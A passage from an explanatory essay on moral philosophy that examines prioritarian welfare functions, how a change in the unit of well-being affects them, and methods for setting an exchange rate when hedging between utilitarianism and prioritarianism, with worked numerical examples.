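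Atkinson functions also have a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, no gain to one person can make up for halving the level of someone who started equally well off. The square root has no ceiling, so if two people start at 64 and one falls to 16, a rise to 144 for the other makes up for the loss. An agent who accepts a 50 per cent loss between 64 and 16 but rejects a ceiling has a reason to choose the square root over its Kolm-Pollak counterpart.

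### Changing the unit of well-being

Well-being has no natural unit. Nebel calls the unit of one arbitrary scale a util and the unit of another a shmutil, and says it would be ridiculous if the better outcome depended on which one we used. That would be like agreeing to run a distance given in miles and refusing to run the same distance given in kilometres. More generally, Adler's Fundamental Principle of Invariance requires a theory to rank outcomes the same way under any two measures that contain the same information about people's well-being.

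Let a util be the unit used in the running choice so far, and let a shmutil be ten utils. The two people are then at 6.4 and 1.6 shmutils and stand to gain 0.8 and 0.6 respectively.

Atkinson functions pass the test. Multiplying every level by a positive number c multiplies every Atkinson value by c^(1−γ) or, when γ = 1, adds log c to it. Neither change affects the ranking if the population is fixed. The Kolm-Pollak function seems to fail. With λ = 0.0144 and levels in utils, the gain to the better-off person is worth 0.043 and the gain to the worse-off person 0.066. With the same number for λ but levels in shmutils, the ranking of the two gains reverses, because the better-off person's gain is worth 0.0105 and the worse-off person's 0.0084.

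Nebel defines "multiplicative invariance" as the condition that multiplying everyone's level by the same positive number never changes a ranking. When all levels are positive, the Atkinson functions are the only prioritarian functions that satisfy it, which is why Adler favours them. Nebel used the case of four people at zero to prove that no prioritarian function satisfies it when levels can be positive or negative. The proof depends on starting at zero, the only level that doubling leaves unchanged. If everyone's level has to be positive, doubling changes the starting point too, so the contradiction does not arise.

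### Giving λ a unit

Prioritarians who want to allow for lives below neutral have to give up multiplicative invariance. The Kolm-Pollak function is an obvious choice because it is increasing and concave at every welfare level, positive or negative. They still have to explain the reversal in the shmutil calculation.

According to Nebel, the calculation converted the levels but not λ. A well-being level has a dimension, like a mass of 5 kilograms, but an exponent has to be a pure number. The product λw can be a pure number only if λ has the unit 1/util. A λ of 0.0144 per util is therefore 0.144 per shmutil, just as a price of $2 per egg is $24 per dozen. For the person at 64 utils, λw is the same with either unit (0.0144 × 64 = 0.144 × 6.4). The Kolm-Pollak values therefore stay the same, and so does the verdict.

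Multiplicative invariance goes further, because it also applies when everyone really becomes ten times better off. Nebel explains the difference using trees that start at one metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for one year and another for two years, while Bob grows two trees for one year and nine months each. Bob's trees are taller on average, at 3.4 metres to Ann's 3. If every tree grows for twelve times as long, Ann's are taller on average, because one of them has doubled 24 times. This reversal comes from a real change in how long the trees grow. Counting the original times in months would leave the trees' heights the same, so the reversal doesn't show that years are the correct unit of time.

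A real change in well-being might reasonably alter a moral ranking too. Nebel considers a theory that gives priority to the worse off only when they are below a high threshold, such as 50. It ranks two people at 45 above one at 60 and one at 30. If everyone's well-being doubles, the choice is between two people at 90 and a pair at 120 and 60. Everyone is then above the threshold, so the theory ranks the options equally. We might reject the theory for other reasons, but not because well-being lacks a natural unit.

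In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) develops the idea by describing well-being without numbers. λ is then an amount of well-being, and the Kolm-Pollak formula uses the ratio of each person's level to λ. A larger λ means less priority, and a parameter of 0.0144 per util corresponds to a λ of about 69 utils. Suppose everyone in one outcome is at λ, while in another outcome half the people are at half of λ and the rest are at twice λ. The Kolm-Pollak ranking puts the equal outcome first. If everyone's well-being were halved, it would put the unequal outcome first, because that outcome would still have the higher average and the gaps between people would be smaller.

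Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, separate real changes in well-being from changes of unit in a different way. They attach a scale to each set of well-being numbers to specify what the numbers mean, and let the ranking of the numbers differ between scales.

In their example, society maximises total well-being as long as everyone reaches a minimum level of 25, and otherwise chooses the outcome whose worst-off person is better off. Outcome x gives two people 40 and 70, and outcome y gives them 50 each, so x is better because its total is higher. If all well-being falls by half, x gives them 20 and 35 and y gives them 25 each. Someone in x is now below the minimum, so y is better. Halving the unit as well returns the numbers for x and y to their original values but raises the minimum to 50, so y is still better. The ranking differs from the original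 one, even though the numbers for x and y are the same, because those numbers now represent lives with half as much well-being.

On this approach, an agent can choose, for one scale, any ranking that satisfies the other axioms the agent accepts. The requirement that a mere change of unit makes no difference then settles the ranking for every other scale. Nebel objects that anyone who takes this approach gives up on finding a single function that works whichever scale we use. He also finds it unclear how to specify what welfare numbers mean, the way a marking rubric specifies what an A means.

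The disagreement makes no difference to the calculations or the verdicts. Morreau and Weymark's approach would use one Kolm-Pollak function with a λ of 0.0144 for utils and another with a λ of 0.144 for shmutils. Nebel's approach uses a single function with a λ of 0.0144 per util. The agent has to write down the unit in both cases.

Adler, as quoted by Nebel, defends multiplicative invariance by arguing that two measures differing only by a constant factor contain the same information about levels, differences and ratios. He concludes that a theory whose ranking depends on which measure we use must rely on information that neither contains. Nebel answers that this argument supports only invariance to changes of unit. Adler could reply that ratios are the only facts about well-being that matter morally, which would support the stronger condition. Nebel accepts that this may be true but points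 out that it is a further moral claim that needs its own argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Adler wrote with Nils Holtug in 2025, doesn't include multiplicative invariance in its definition of prioritarianism.

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel considers a stronger argument for the condition. We may be able to tell how well off people are only by comparing lives with one another. If everyone were twice as well off as we think, all the ratios between lives would be the same, so we might never find out. If a theory's rankings depended on that difference, there would then be some we could never know. Nebel replies that we would still know many rankings, such as those where one outcome is better for everyone. We might also use our judgements about which outcomes are better as evidence of how well off people are. He concedes that theories without a special constant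 are simpler, and that this counts in their favour if other things are equal.

In practice, an agent might choose λ by working backwards from the leaky transfer. If they would accept losing at most half of a small transfer between two particular lives, then λ is log 2 divided by the welfare gap between those lives. They don't need to know how many utils the gap contains. If they think some lives are worse than neutral, a function that can evaluate those lives seems worth the extra constant.

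### What a change of unit does to a hedge

An agent who accepts only prioritarianism and uses an Atkinson function for lives above neutral can ignore the unit, but an agent who hedges between prioritarianism and utilitarianism cannot. With g(w) = √w, equal credence in the two theories and an exchange rate of k = 16, the prioritarian margin of 0.205 in the running choice becomes 3.28 when multiplied by k. This is more than the utilitarian margin of 2, so the worse-off person gets the benefit.

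If we instead count well-being in hundredths of a util, the two people are at 6,400 and 1,600, and their possible gains are 800 and 600. The utilitarian margin becomes a hundred times as large, but the margin in square roots becomes only ten times as large.

| Unit of well-being | k | Utilitarian margin | Prioritarian margin × k | Who gets the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Util | 16 | 2 | 3.28 | Worse-off person |
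| Hundredth of a util | 16 | 200 | 32.8 | Better-off person |
| Hundredth of a util | 160 | 200 | 328 | Worse-off person |

If the agent leaves k at 16, the benefit goes to the better-off person, although nothing about either person's life has changed. In general, multiplying levels by c multiplies utilitarian differences by c and Atkinson differences by c^(1−γ). The ratio of utilitarian to Atkinson differences is therefore multiplied by c^γ, so the agent has to multiply k by c^γ to compensate.

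The square root of a welfare level in utils is in util^(1/2). The exchange rate k converts it into utils, so k is also in util^(1/2). An exchange rate of 16 util^(1/2) becomes 160 when the unit shrinks to a hundredth of a util. For other Atkinson functions, k is in util^γ, which is utils for the logarithm (γ = 1) and utils squared for γ = 2.

The agent should not adjust k if people's lives really change. Suppose the two people were a hundred times better off, at 6,400 and 1,600 utils, and the agent could give either 800 utils to the better-off person or 600 to the worse-off one. The levels are the same numbers as in the last two rows of the table, but k is still 16 because the unit is still the util. The benefit should now go to the better-off person, because the stakes have become a hundred times as large on the utilitarian view and only ten times as large on the prioritarian one.

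The hedged ranking therefore violates multiplicative invariance, even though utilitarianism and the square-root version of prioritarianism both satisfy it. The hedge gives each person's level w a value of pw + (1 − p)k√w. Unless the agent is certain of utilitarianism, this function is increasing and strictly concave, so the hedged ranking is prioritarian. But if the agent has some credence in both theories, the function is not in the Atkinson family. An agent who chose an Atkinson function to avoid a constant with a unit therefore still has one, k.

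If λ in a Kolm-Pollak function has the right unit, changing the unit of well-being doesn't affect the prioritarian ranking, but it can still affect the hedge. Nebel mentions in a footnote that the function needs a second constant, because its values are pure numbers. In a hedge, k can be that constant, measured in utils. With λ at 0.0144 per util, the Kolm-Pollak margin in the running choice is 0.0226 in favour of the worse-off person, whatever unit we use for well-being. Multiplying this by a k of 120 utils gives 2.71 utils, which outweighs the utilitarian margin of 2. If the agent switches to hundredths of a util, k has to become 12,000.

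Moving the zero can also change the hedged choice. Lowering the zero by c adds c to everyone's level, which multiplies every Kolm-Pollak value by e^(−λc). Neither theory's ranking changes, but the prioritarian margins shrink while the utilitarian margins stay the same, so prioritarianism has less influence on the hedged choice. With this λ, lowering the zero by 48 utils halves every Kolm-Pollak value. The prioritarian margin falls from 2.71 utils to 1.35, and the hedged choice now gives the benefit to the better-off person. Doubling k to 240 utils restores the original choice.

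An exchange rate of "16" is therefore meaningless without the priority function and the unit of welfare. Even with welfare measured in utils, a rate of 16 for √w is equivalent to a rate of 8 for 2√w, the standard Atkinson function with γ = 0.5. The agent has to write something like "k = 16 util^(1/2) for g(w) = √w, with w in utils above the neutral life". The agent also has to define the util, for instance as 1/48 of the welfare gap between the two people's lives in the running choice.

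## Why a shared welfare scale does not fix the exchange rate

An agent who has written down the welfare measure, the priority function and their units still has no number for the exchange rate k. The number does not follow from what the two theories share, even though utilitarians and prioritarians both value well-being and the agent measures it for both theories on one scale with one zero.

Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that any gain in well-being is good, whoever receives it. Many pairs of moral theories have less in common. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) quotes James Hudson, an early critic of hedging, who imagined an agent torn between the view that only pleasure is good and the view that only self-realisation is. The agent is certain that either pleasure or self-realisation is worthless, and Hudson concluded that the two could have no common measure. His argument does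 not apply to utilitarians and prioritarians, because they both value well-being.

A shared value seems to settle the exchange rate between some theories. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. The natural way to put them on one scale is to give human lives the same value on both. If a human life is worth 1 unit on both theories and an animal life is worth half a unit on the broader one, then adding 800 animals to a world of 100 humans raises its value from 100 to 500 on the broader theory and leaves it at 100 on the human-only one.

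To do the same for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, we need something that has the same value under both theories. Saving lives looks promising. If two people would have identical lives, both theories imply that saving two is twice as good as saving one, and that saving one for certain is just as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving two. Perhaps the step from saving one life to saving two can serve as the common unit.

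### Annie and Betty

MacAskill and colleagues test this idea with the case of Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if they get a certain drug. In the example, a person's well-being level is the number of years they live, and the priority function is the square root.

Suppose first that Annie and Betty are both at welfare level 16. Saving one of them raises her level from 16 to 25, which is worth 9 utilitarian units or √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit. If saving the second person has the same value on both theories, k is 9.

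Now suppose that they are both 64. Saving one of them raises her level from 64 to 73. This is still worth 9 utilitarian units, but only 0.544 prioritarian units, so k is about 16.5. (The book rounds 0.544 to 0.5 and gives a rate of about 18.)

The exchange rate cannot be both 9 and 16.5, and the difference can change what the agent does. In the running choice, an agent with equal credence in the two theories favours the person at 16 only if k is above about 9.75. The agent therefore gives the benefit to the person at 64 if we use the rate of 9 from the 16-year-olds, but to the person at 16 if we use the rate of 16.5 from the 64-year-olds.

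We cannot infer anything about k from the judgement that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, because any theory that adds up a value for each person implies it. This includes a theory that adds up 100√w and even one that adds up w², which favours the better off. Utilitarians and prioritarians also no longer agree when the lives differ. If Annie is 16 and Betty is 64, a utilitarian still thinks that saving both is twice as good as saving Annie alone, but the prioritarian thinks it is only 1.54 times as good.

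Using a different exchange rate for each benefit, so that both theories always assign it the same size, would convert prioritarianism into utilitarianism before the agent weighed one against the other. With the square root, the rate for raising a person from level a to level b is √a + √b. In the running choice, the rate is 16.49 for the person at 64 and 8.69 for the person at 16. Multiplying the prioritarian gains of 0.485 and 0.690 by these rates gives 8 and 6, which are the utilitarian gains.

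The philosophers Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli each proposed a way of comparing theories that runs into this problem. In 2006, Ross suggested finding two options whose difference in value we know to be the same on both theories, and using that difference as the unit. In 2009, Sepielli gave a test for finding such a difference, which uses three options, A, B and C. If both theories agree on the ratio of the difference between A and B to the difference between B and C, we should treat the difference between A and B as equally large on both.

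The options of saving both women, saving Annie alone and saving neither pass Sepielli's test at either age, since the ratio is 1 on both theories. The test therefore implies both that k is 9 and that k is 16.5. Every ratio among some options can be the same on two theories even if the amount at stake is different. MacAskill credits Toby Ord with first noticing the inconsistency, and Sepielli withdrew the proposal in 2010 because of it.

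### Agreement at a single level

The inconsistency does not depend on the square root or on the ages in the example. Suppose the agent has fixed some value of k. Giving a small amount of well-being, Δ, to a person at level w adds Δ to the utilitarian total. It adds about g′(w)Δ to the prioritarian total, where g′(w) is the slope of g at that level, and multiplying by k converts this into utilitarian units. The two theories value the benefit equally only if

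k · g′(w) = 1

Because g is strictly concave, its slope falls as w rises, so this equation can hold at no more than one level. If it held at every level between 20 and 30, for example, g would be a straight line with slope 1/k over that range, and prioritarianism would give no priority to a person at 20 over a person at 30.

For the square root, the level of agreement is k²/4, so a rate of 9 makes the theories agree about a small benefit to someone at 20.25. They also agree about a larger benefit that raises someone from a to b if √a + √b = 9, such as a rise from 16 to 25, from 9 to 36 or from 4 to 49. In each case, the prioritarian counts the part of the gain below 20.25 for more than the utilitarian does and the part above it for less, and the two differences cancel. No single rate can make the theories agree about two benefits in ranges that do not overlap, such as 16 to 25 and 64 to 73.

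The Kolm-Pollak function has the same property. With λ at 0.0144 per util, the theories agree about a small benefit at level 16 if k is about 87 utils, and at level 64 if k is about twice that. An agent could make the theories agree at one level, but a shared welfare scale gives no reason to choose 16 over 64.

### More concern for the worse off or less for the better off

MacAskill and colleagues describe two ways prioritarianism might differ from utilitarianism. A prioritarian might share the utilitarian's concern for everyone and have extra concern for the worse off, or might care about the worse off exactly as much as a utilitarian does and care less about the better off. Either interpretation can represent the same prioritarian ranking.

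The table shows how much a small benefit counts under the square root for two values of k. On utilitarianism, it always counts as 1.

| Recipient's level | Weight if k = 8 | Weight if k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the running choice, setting k to 8 gives the person at 64 less weight than utilitarianism does, while setting it to 16 gives the person at 16 more. Either way, the ratio between their weights is 2, so someone certain of prioritarianism can ignore the difference. Someone evenly divided between the theories cannot, because the prioritarian margin is worth 1.64 utilitarian units if k is 8 and 3.28 if k is 16. The first is smaller than the utilitarian margin of 2, and the second is larger.

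The usual descriptions of prioritarianism do not favour either reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as giving "extra weight" to gains and losses for people at lower levels. That weight is extra compared with what the same theory gives to a better-off person's gains, not necessarily compared with utilitarianism. Parfit's statement that benefits matter more the worse off people are also compares recipients. It leaves open whether a benefit to someone at 16 matters more than utilitarians think.

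Neither reading can hold at every level if g is an Atkinson function. The slope of g grows without limit as w approaches zero, so for any positive k, prioritarians give more weight than utilitarians to people who are badly off enough. In the column for k = 8, for instance, a person at 4 gets double weight. The slope also approaches zero as w rises, so prioritarians give less weight than utilitarians to people who are well off enough. The agent therefore has to choose the welfare level below which people count for more than they do under utilitarianism and above which they count for less.

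### Fixed points and shared reasons

Sepielli later also suggested that the difference in value between two precisely described actions, such as listening to music and killing for fun, might define a unit that all moral theories share, just as a particular metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories disagree too much for this to work, since an egoist and a utilitarian, for example, will disagree about how much worse the killing is. They raise a similar problem for defining the unit by a choice that affects only the agent, such as whether to stop writing and drink a cup of tea. If we care about total well-being, the value of the tea doesn't depend on the size of the population, but if we care about average well-being, it shrinks as the population grows.

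Prioritarians and utilitarians would disagree about both examples too. For a prioritarian, how bad the killing is depends on how well the victim's life has gone, and the value of the tea depends on how well off the drinker is. To define a unit using these actions, we would have to specify both people's welfare levels, and different levels would give different exchange rates.

A more promising approach is to look at why theories value what they do. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney imagines Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. She considers one theory that values only pleasure and another that values both, with an exchange rate between them. Because Clara is sure about pleasure, Tarsney thinks she can give a unit of it the same value on both theories. Suppose she has equal credence in them, and an option produces 10 units of pleasure plus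 beauty that the second theory values as much as 4 more units. The option is then worth 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12.

For Tarsney, both theories must value pleasure and give the same account of why it is valuable and how valuable it is. Suppose Clara thought that pleasure had objective value if the first theory was true, but that its value depended on people's attitudes if the second was true. She would then have no obvious reason to give it the same value under both theories.

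MacAskill and colleagues test the idea of shared categories of reasons, which they attribute to Tarsney, on an agent with equal credence in three theories:

- One values pleasure and knowledge, and counts a unit of each equally.
- Another values knowledge and beauty, and also counts a unit of each equally.
- The last values beauty and pleasure, and counts a unit of beauty as worth two units of pleasure.

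If each good has the same value wherever it appears, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge, which is worth a unit of beauty, which is worth two units of pleasure. This is a contradiction, even though the agent's credences do not seem irrational.

MacAskill and colleagues report Tarsney's answer that equal value across theories is only a default. If the theories' internal exchange rates conflict, the agent needs some belief that explains why pleasure, for instance, is worth more on one theory than on another, and is irrational without one. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because sceptics deny that an agent must have any beliefs about how values compare between theories. They also object that an account of these comparisons should explain what makes them true.

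Tarsney can reply that he is defending only the modest claim that comparisons are sometimes possible, so difficult cases do not rule out hedging altogether. Clara's case is enough to support that claim. Her comparison is based on the exchange rate between pleasure and beauty within the broader theory and on her settled view of pleasure. A sceptic who still refuses to compare the theories must explain why the value of pleasure should depend on whether beauty is also valuable. This seems a good defence of the modest claim, but it relies on the theories agreeing about the good they share.

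### Reasons to benefit people

Utilitarians and prioritarians both recognise reasons to benefit people, but only prioritarians think the strength of those reasons depends on how well off the recipient is. If we treat all these reasons as one category, they have no single strength under prioritarianism that we could set equal to their strength under utilitarianism. If we treat reasons to benefit people at each level of welfare as a separate category, each category gives a different exchange rate, as Annie and Betty did.

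Tarsney considers a simpler version of this problem. Simone is divided between utilitarianism and a theory that gives the interests of people below some threshold of well-being twice the weight of the interests of people above it. Compared with utilitarianism, this theory could give more weight to people below the threshold or less to people above it. Tarsney would decide which by looking at why the theory treats them differently. If fairness or equality provides a further reason to raise people to the threshold, or if deprivation is bad in itself, in addition to the suffering it causes, then people below the threshold get more weight. If the reason is instead that someone who has enough can no longer reasonably demand that others care about her well-being as much as their own, then people above the threshold get less weight.

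These explanations do not easily fit standard prioritarianism. Parfit contrasted his view with the claim that inequality is bad in itself, so he could not explain priority by adding equality as a separate value. The explanation based on what people can demand of one another also fits poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats prioritarianism as a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse, and an outcome can be better even if nobody is entitled to demand it.

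Treating deprivation as a separate evil is more compatible with Parfit's view, but it does not fit the square-root function. With k at 16, a person's prioritarian value in utilitarian units is 16√w. This is the utilitarian value, w, plus a remainder of 16√w − w. The remainder rises until w reaches 64 and falls after that. If the remainder measures relief from deprivation, raising someone's welfare from 64 to 72 makes their deprivation slightly worse, which makes no sense.

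A prioritarian who sees priority as an addition to utilitarian value could instead use g(w) = w + c√w, where c is positive. Its slope is always above 1, and the shared term w gives a good reason to set k at 1. But this is a different moral view from the square root, because it always counts a small benefit at level 16 as less than twice the same benefit at level 64. The agent would also have to choose c. If c is 16, the function ranks outcomes exactly as an evenly divided agent does when hedging between utilitarianism and √w with k at 16. Choosing c is therefore the same problem as choosing k, except that the choice is now made within the prioritarian theory.

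Many prioritarians may regard it as a basic moral fact, with no further explanation, that benefits to the worse off matter more. For a version of Simone's theory like this, Tarsney suggests a rough comparison on which it is plausible that people below the threshold get at least as much weight as they do under utilitarianism, and people above it get no more. The weight on people below the threshold is then between one and two times the utilitarian weight.

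Applying the same limits to the two people in the running choice gives a k between 8 and 16. For every k in that range, the benefit goes to the person at 16 if the agent's credence in utilitarianism is below about 45 per cent, and to the person at 64 if it is above about 62 per cent. Between those figures, including at 50 per cent, the answer depends on k.

Simone's theory has only two weights, so it is clear which people the limits apply to. With a smooth priority function, we have to decide whose levels count as the lowest and the highest. If we include everyone in a population whose levels run from 1 to 100, k can be anything from 2 to 20. The running choice is then unsettled for any credence in utilitarianism between about 17 and 67 per cent, even though it does not affect the people at 1 and 100.

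## Methods for setting the exchange rate

A shared welfare scale does not determine k, so an agent has to set it another way. Philosophers have proposed several methods, though some think none of them works. We can compare them using the running choice, where an agent with equal credence in the two theories helps the person at 16 only if k is above about 9.75. The priority function is √w throughout, and welfare levels are in utils.

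### Picking a reference level

The most direct method is to choose a welfare level, w*, and assume that a small benefit to someone at that level matters equally on both theories. For the square root function, k is then 2√w*. The prioritarian margin in the table has to exceed the utilitarian margin of 2.

| Reference level (w*) | k | Prioritarian margin × k | Who gets the benefit (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
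| 9 | 6 | 1.23 | Better-off person |
| 16 | 8 | 1.64 | Better-off person |
| 23.8 | 9.75 | 2.00 | Tie |
| 36 | 12 | 2.46 | Worse-off person |
| 64 | 16 | 3.28 | Worse-off person |

Every k implies a reference level of k²/4, so an agent who prefers another method can still use this one to check whether the result is plausible.

In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) explains how an agent could justify such a comparison. He imagines someone who is unsure whether to eat a fish because W. D. Ross and Peter Singer disagree about it. Each philosopher has published a function to maximise, but the agent has no reason to think the two functions use the same unit.

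Aboodi contrasts this agent with Inti, who builds both hypotheses from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she values eating the fish at 1 and going without it at −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, she values eating the fish at −6. Going without it stays at −1, because she has good reason to think her disappointment is equally bad on both hypotheses. If she gives the two hypotheses equal credence, eating the fish has an average value of −2.5, so she should go without it. Her comparison is justified because she used the same unit of value for both hypotheses.

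Someone torn between utilitarianism and prioritarianism may, like Inti, be confident about how much it matters to help a comfortable person at 64, and unsure only whether a person at 16 has a stronger claim than utilitarians allow. They can then set w* at 64, and they help the person at 16. Someone else may be confident about how much it matters to help a person at 16, and doubt that helping a comfortable person matters as much. They can set w* at 16, and they help the person at 64. Someone who knows prioritarianism only from books may have no settled judgement at either level, and for them any reference level is arbitrary.

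Defining the reference level by the people who happen to exist is also risky. In a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post about combining moral theories, a reader proposes giving one dollar the same value on every theory. The problem, as the reader later points out, is that the less an agent spends on what a theory values, the more another dollar would achieve by that theory's standards. Equalising the value of a dollar then reduces the theory's weight, so the agent spends even less on it.

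A reference level can have a similar effect. Suppose w* is the level of the median person, and a disaster lowers that level from 64 to 16. The exchange rate falls from 16 to 8, which halves prioritarianism's influence just as people become worse off. The agent can avoid this by setting w* at the level of a particular kind of life, described in detail, whether or not anyone lives it.

Public bodies make a comparable choice when they give some people's benefits extra weight. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should fund. It measures health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. NICE gives more weight to QALYs for patients with very severe conditions, as Wailoo explains in *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (2024, updated September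 2026). *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*, by Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues, reports the current weights as 1.2 and 1.7, while other patients' QALYs have a weight of 1. The weight depends on how much health the patients lose compared with other people of the same age and sex, both in total and as a proportion. In terms of the leaky transfer, a weight of 1.7 means accepting a loss of up to 41 per cent.

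NICE in effect uses patients with less severe conditions as its reference group. It could have set the weight for the most severe conditions at 1 and reduced the others to 0.71 and 0.59. The ratios between the weights would be the same, but fewer treatments would pass, because NICE compares the cost of a weighted QALY with a fixed threshold. NICE chose its actual weights partly to keep the average weight per decision about the same as under an earlier rule, which favoured treatments at the end of life.

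The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, objects in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* that NICE has explained little about how it set the weights or how they relate to public preferences. After a public dialogue, NICE recommended studying whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match the public's values. Even if they do, they would not measure priority to people whose whole lives go badly, because NICE looks at the health that patients stand to lose from now on. An 85-year-old who has had an excellent life can therefore still qualify for the highest weight.

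Economists also choose a reference group when they put equity weights on the damage from carbon emissions. Suppose a tonne of carbon costs two people one dollar each, one living on $20,000 a year and the other on $2,000, and that well-being is the logarithm of consumption. If the richer person is the reference, the weights are 1 and 10, and the damage is $11. If the poorer person is the reference, the weights are 0.1 and 1, and the damage is $1.10. A measure that prevents this damage at a cost of $5 to the richer person is worthwhile if the damage is valued at $11, but not if it is valued at $1.10.

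The correct choice here is to measure the damage in the richer person's dollars, because the $5 comes from that person. If an analyst applies the same weights to the $5 as to the damage, the choice of reference makes no difference. The hedge between moral theories has no such solution, because nobody gives up anything that is already measured in both theories' units.

These carbon weights are also no evidence about how much priority to give the worse off, because they reflect only the fact that extra money benefits people less the richer they are, which utilitarians also take into account.

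### Giving each exchange rate its own credence

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that "prioritarianism" names a class of theories. On one theory in the class, a person's life has a value of 8√w utilitarian units, and on another it has a value of 16√w. The two theories rank all outcomes and gambles identically, but every difference in value is twice as large on the second, which MacAskill and colleagues call an amplified version of the first. Rewriting √w as 100√w and adjusting k to match is not amplification, because it leaves the values unchanged. An agent can have some credence in each version, as with any other competing theories.

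MacAskill and colleagues argue that two theories can differ even if they always rank options the same way. In their example, Sophie thinks that the welfare of her family and friends is more valuable than the welfare of strangers. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare is equally valuable, which gives her a utilitarian ranking. She might have decided that personal relationships add no value, so that her family matters less than she thought, or that she is related to everyone in the way that counts, so that strangers matter more than she thought.

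MacAskill and colleagues point to several differences between these two views. The views explain differently why it is good to save a life, and Sophie might find one explanation more plausible than the other. It would make sense for her to be disappointed if she accepted the first view, and to feel a new connection with strangers if she accepted the second. The views can also lead to different choices. If Sophie has 20 per cent credence in one of them and 80 per cent in a non-utilitarian theory, she will act on utilitarianism more often if the 20 per cent is in the second view, because more is at stake on that view.

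They draw on a debate about physical quantities to explain what makes such comparisons true. Comparativists hold that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about which things are more massive than which, so they can't distinguish two worlds that are identical except that everything in one is twice as massive. Absolutists hold that each object has its own quantity of mass, and that comparisons between objects follow from these quantities. They can therefore say that an object in one world has twice the mass of its counterpart in the other.

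MacAskill and colleagues take the absolutist view of choiceworthiness, on which each option has a definite quantity of it. We can then compare the quantity an option would have if utilitarianism were true with the quantity it would have if prioritarianism were true, so the two theories are already on one universal scale. An agent who is a comparativist about value can't use this explanation, and MacAskill and colleagues concede that an absolutist theory and a comparativist one may be incomparable.

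The universal scale makes k meaningful but doesn't determine its value. MacAskill and colleagues would set the value the way we settle other moral questions, by relying on intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. Their one example is that we should have far more credence in a prioritarianism that values a year of healthy life for a typical person in an affluent country about as much as utilitarianism does than in one that values it a million times as much.

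To apply this to the running choice, suppose we measure well-being in years of healthy life and a typical person in an affluent country has 70 of them. A 71st year is worth 1 utilitarian unit and √71 − √70 = 0.0595 prioritarian units, so the theories give it the same value if k is about 16.8. The person at 16 then gets the benefit. Using a less affluent person with 50 healthy years as the reference point lowers k only to about 14.2, so the person at 16 still gets the benefit. An agent who is unsure between several rates can use the credence-weighted average of those rates, as long as the utilitarian unit stays fixed.

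In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) is willing to grant that there is a universal scale, but he thinks this only replaces an arbitrary choice of k with an arbitrary choice of credences. The standard arguments for utilitarianism do not support any particular amplification of it, and he finds it hard to see how any argument could.

Sophie's case suggests a partial answer. If she became a utilitarian because she wanted a simpler theory, she has a reason to favour the version on which relationships add nothing. If she did so because it seemed arbitrary that some people are her relatives and others are not, she has a reason to favour the other version. A former utilitarian drawn to prioritarianism can likewise ask what changed their mind. Reading about Nagel's two children may have convinced them that the disabled child's treatment matters more than they had thought,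 or that the healthy child's extra comfort matters less. The first reaction supports a higher k than the second. But it doesn't help them choose between a k of 16 and a k of 20, so the choice remains partly arbitrary.

A further problem is that an extreme version of prioritarianism can determine who gets the benefit even if the agent considers that version wildly implausible. Suppose an agent is almost sure that k is 16 if prioritarianism is true, but gives one chance in 100,000 to a version on which k is a million times larger. The average k is then about 176, and the person at 16 gets the benefit unless the agent's credence in utilitarianism is above about 95 per cent.

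MacAskill and colleagues accept that high-stakes theories can dominate a decision in this way. They compare this to the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Before anyone had done the calculations, even a small probability of this would have outweighed everything else, and nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seems. They attribute the difficulty to maximising expected value when probabilities are tiny, not to comparing theories. However, physicists could calculate the risk from the atomic test and bring the probability down. Nobody has a similar calculation for rejecting amplified theories, so an agent who uses this method has to rule out extreme versions by judgement.

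### Giving the theories equal say

Other methods use only how each theory's values are distributed across the options. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling the theories so that the distance from the best option to the worst is the same on each. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue instead for equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. On Lockhart's method, k is the range of the utilitarian values divided by the range of the prioritarian values. On the variance method, k is the same ratio calculated with standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) in place of ranges.

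With only two options, both methods equalise the theories' margins. In the running example, this gives k = 9.75, and the options tie at equal credence. At any other credence, the agent follows the more probable theory, because the same amount is at stake under each theory.

The result changes if the agent can also help neither person. The utilitarian values are then 8, 6 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3.40. The prioritarian values are 0.485, 0.690 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.289. So k is about 11.7, and the person at 16 gets the benefit. Adding other options has different effects.

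| Options | k from range | k from variance | Who gets the benefit (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the person at 64, or the person at 16 | 9.75 | 9.75 | Tie |
| As above, or help neither | 11.6 | 11.7 | Worse-off person |
| Help either person, or take 10 units from the person at 16 | 8.0 | 8.0 | Better-off person |
| Help the person at 64, help neither, or help the person at 16 on any of five days | 11.6 | 9.66 | Worse-off person by range, better-off person by variance |

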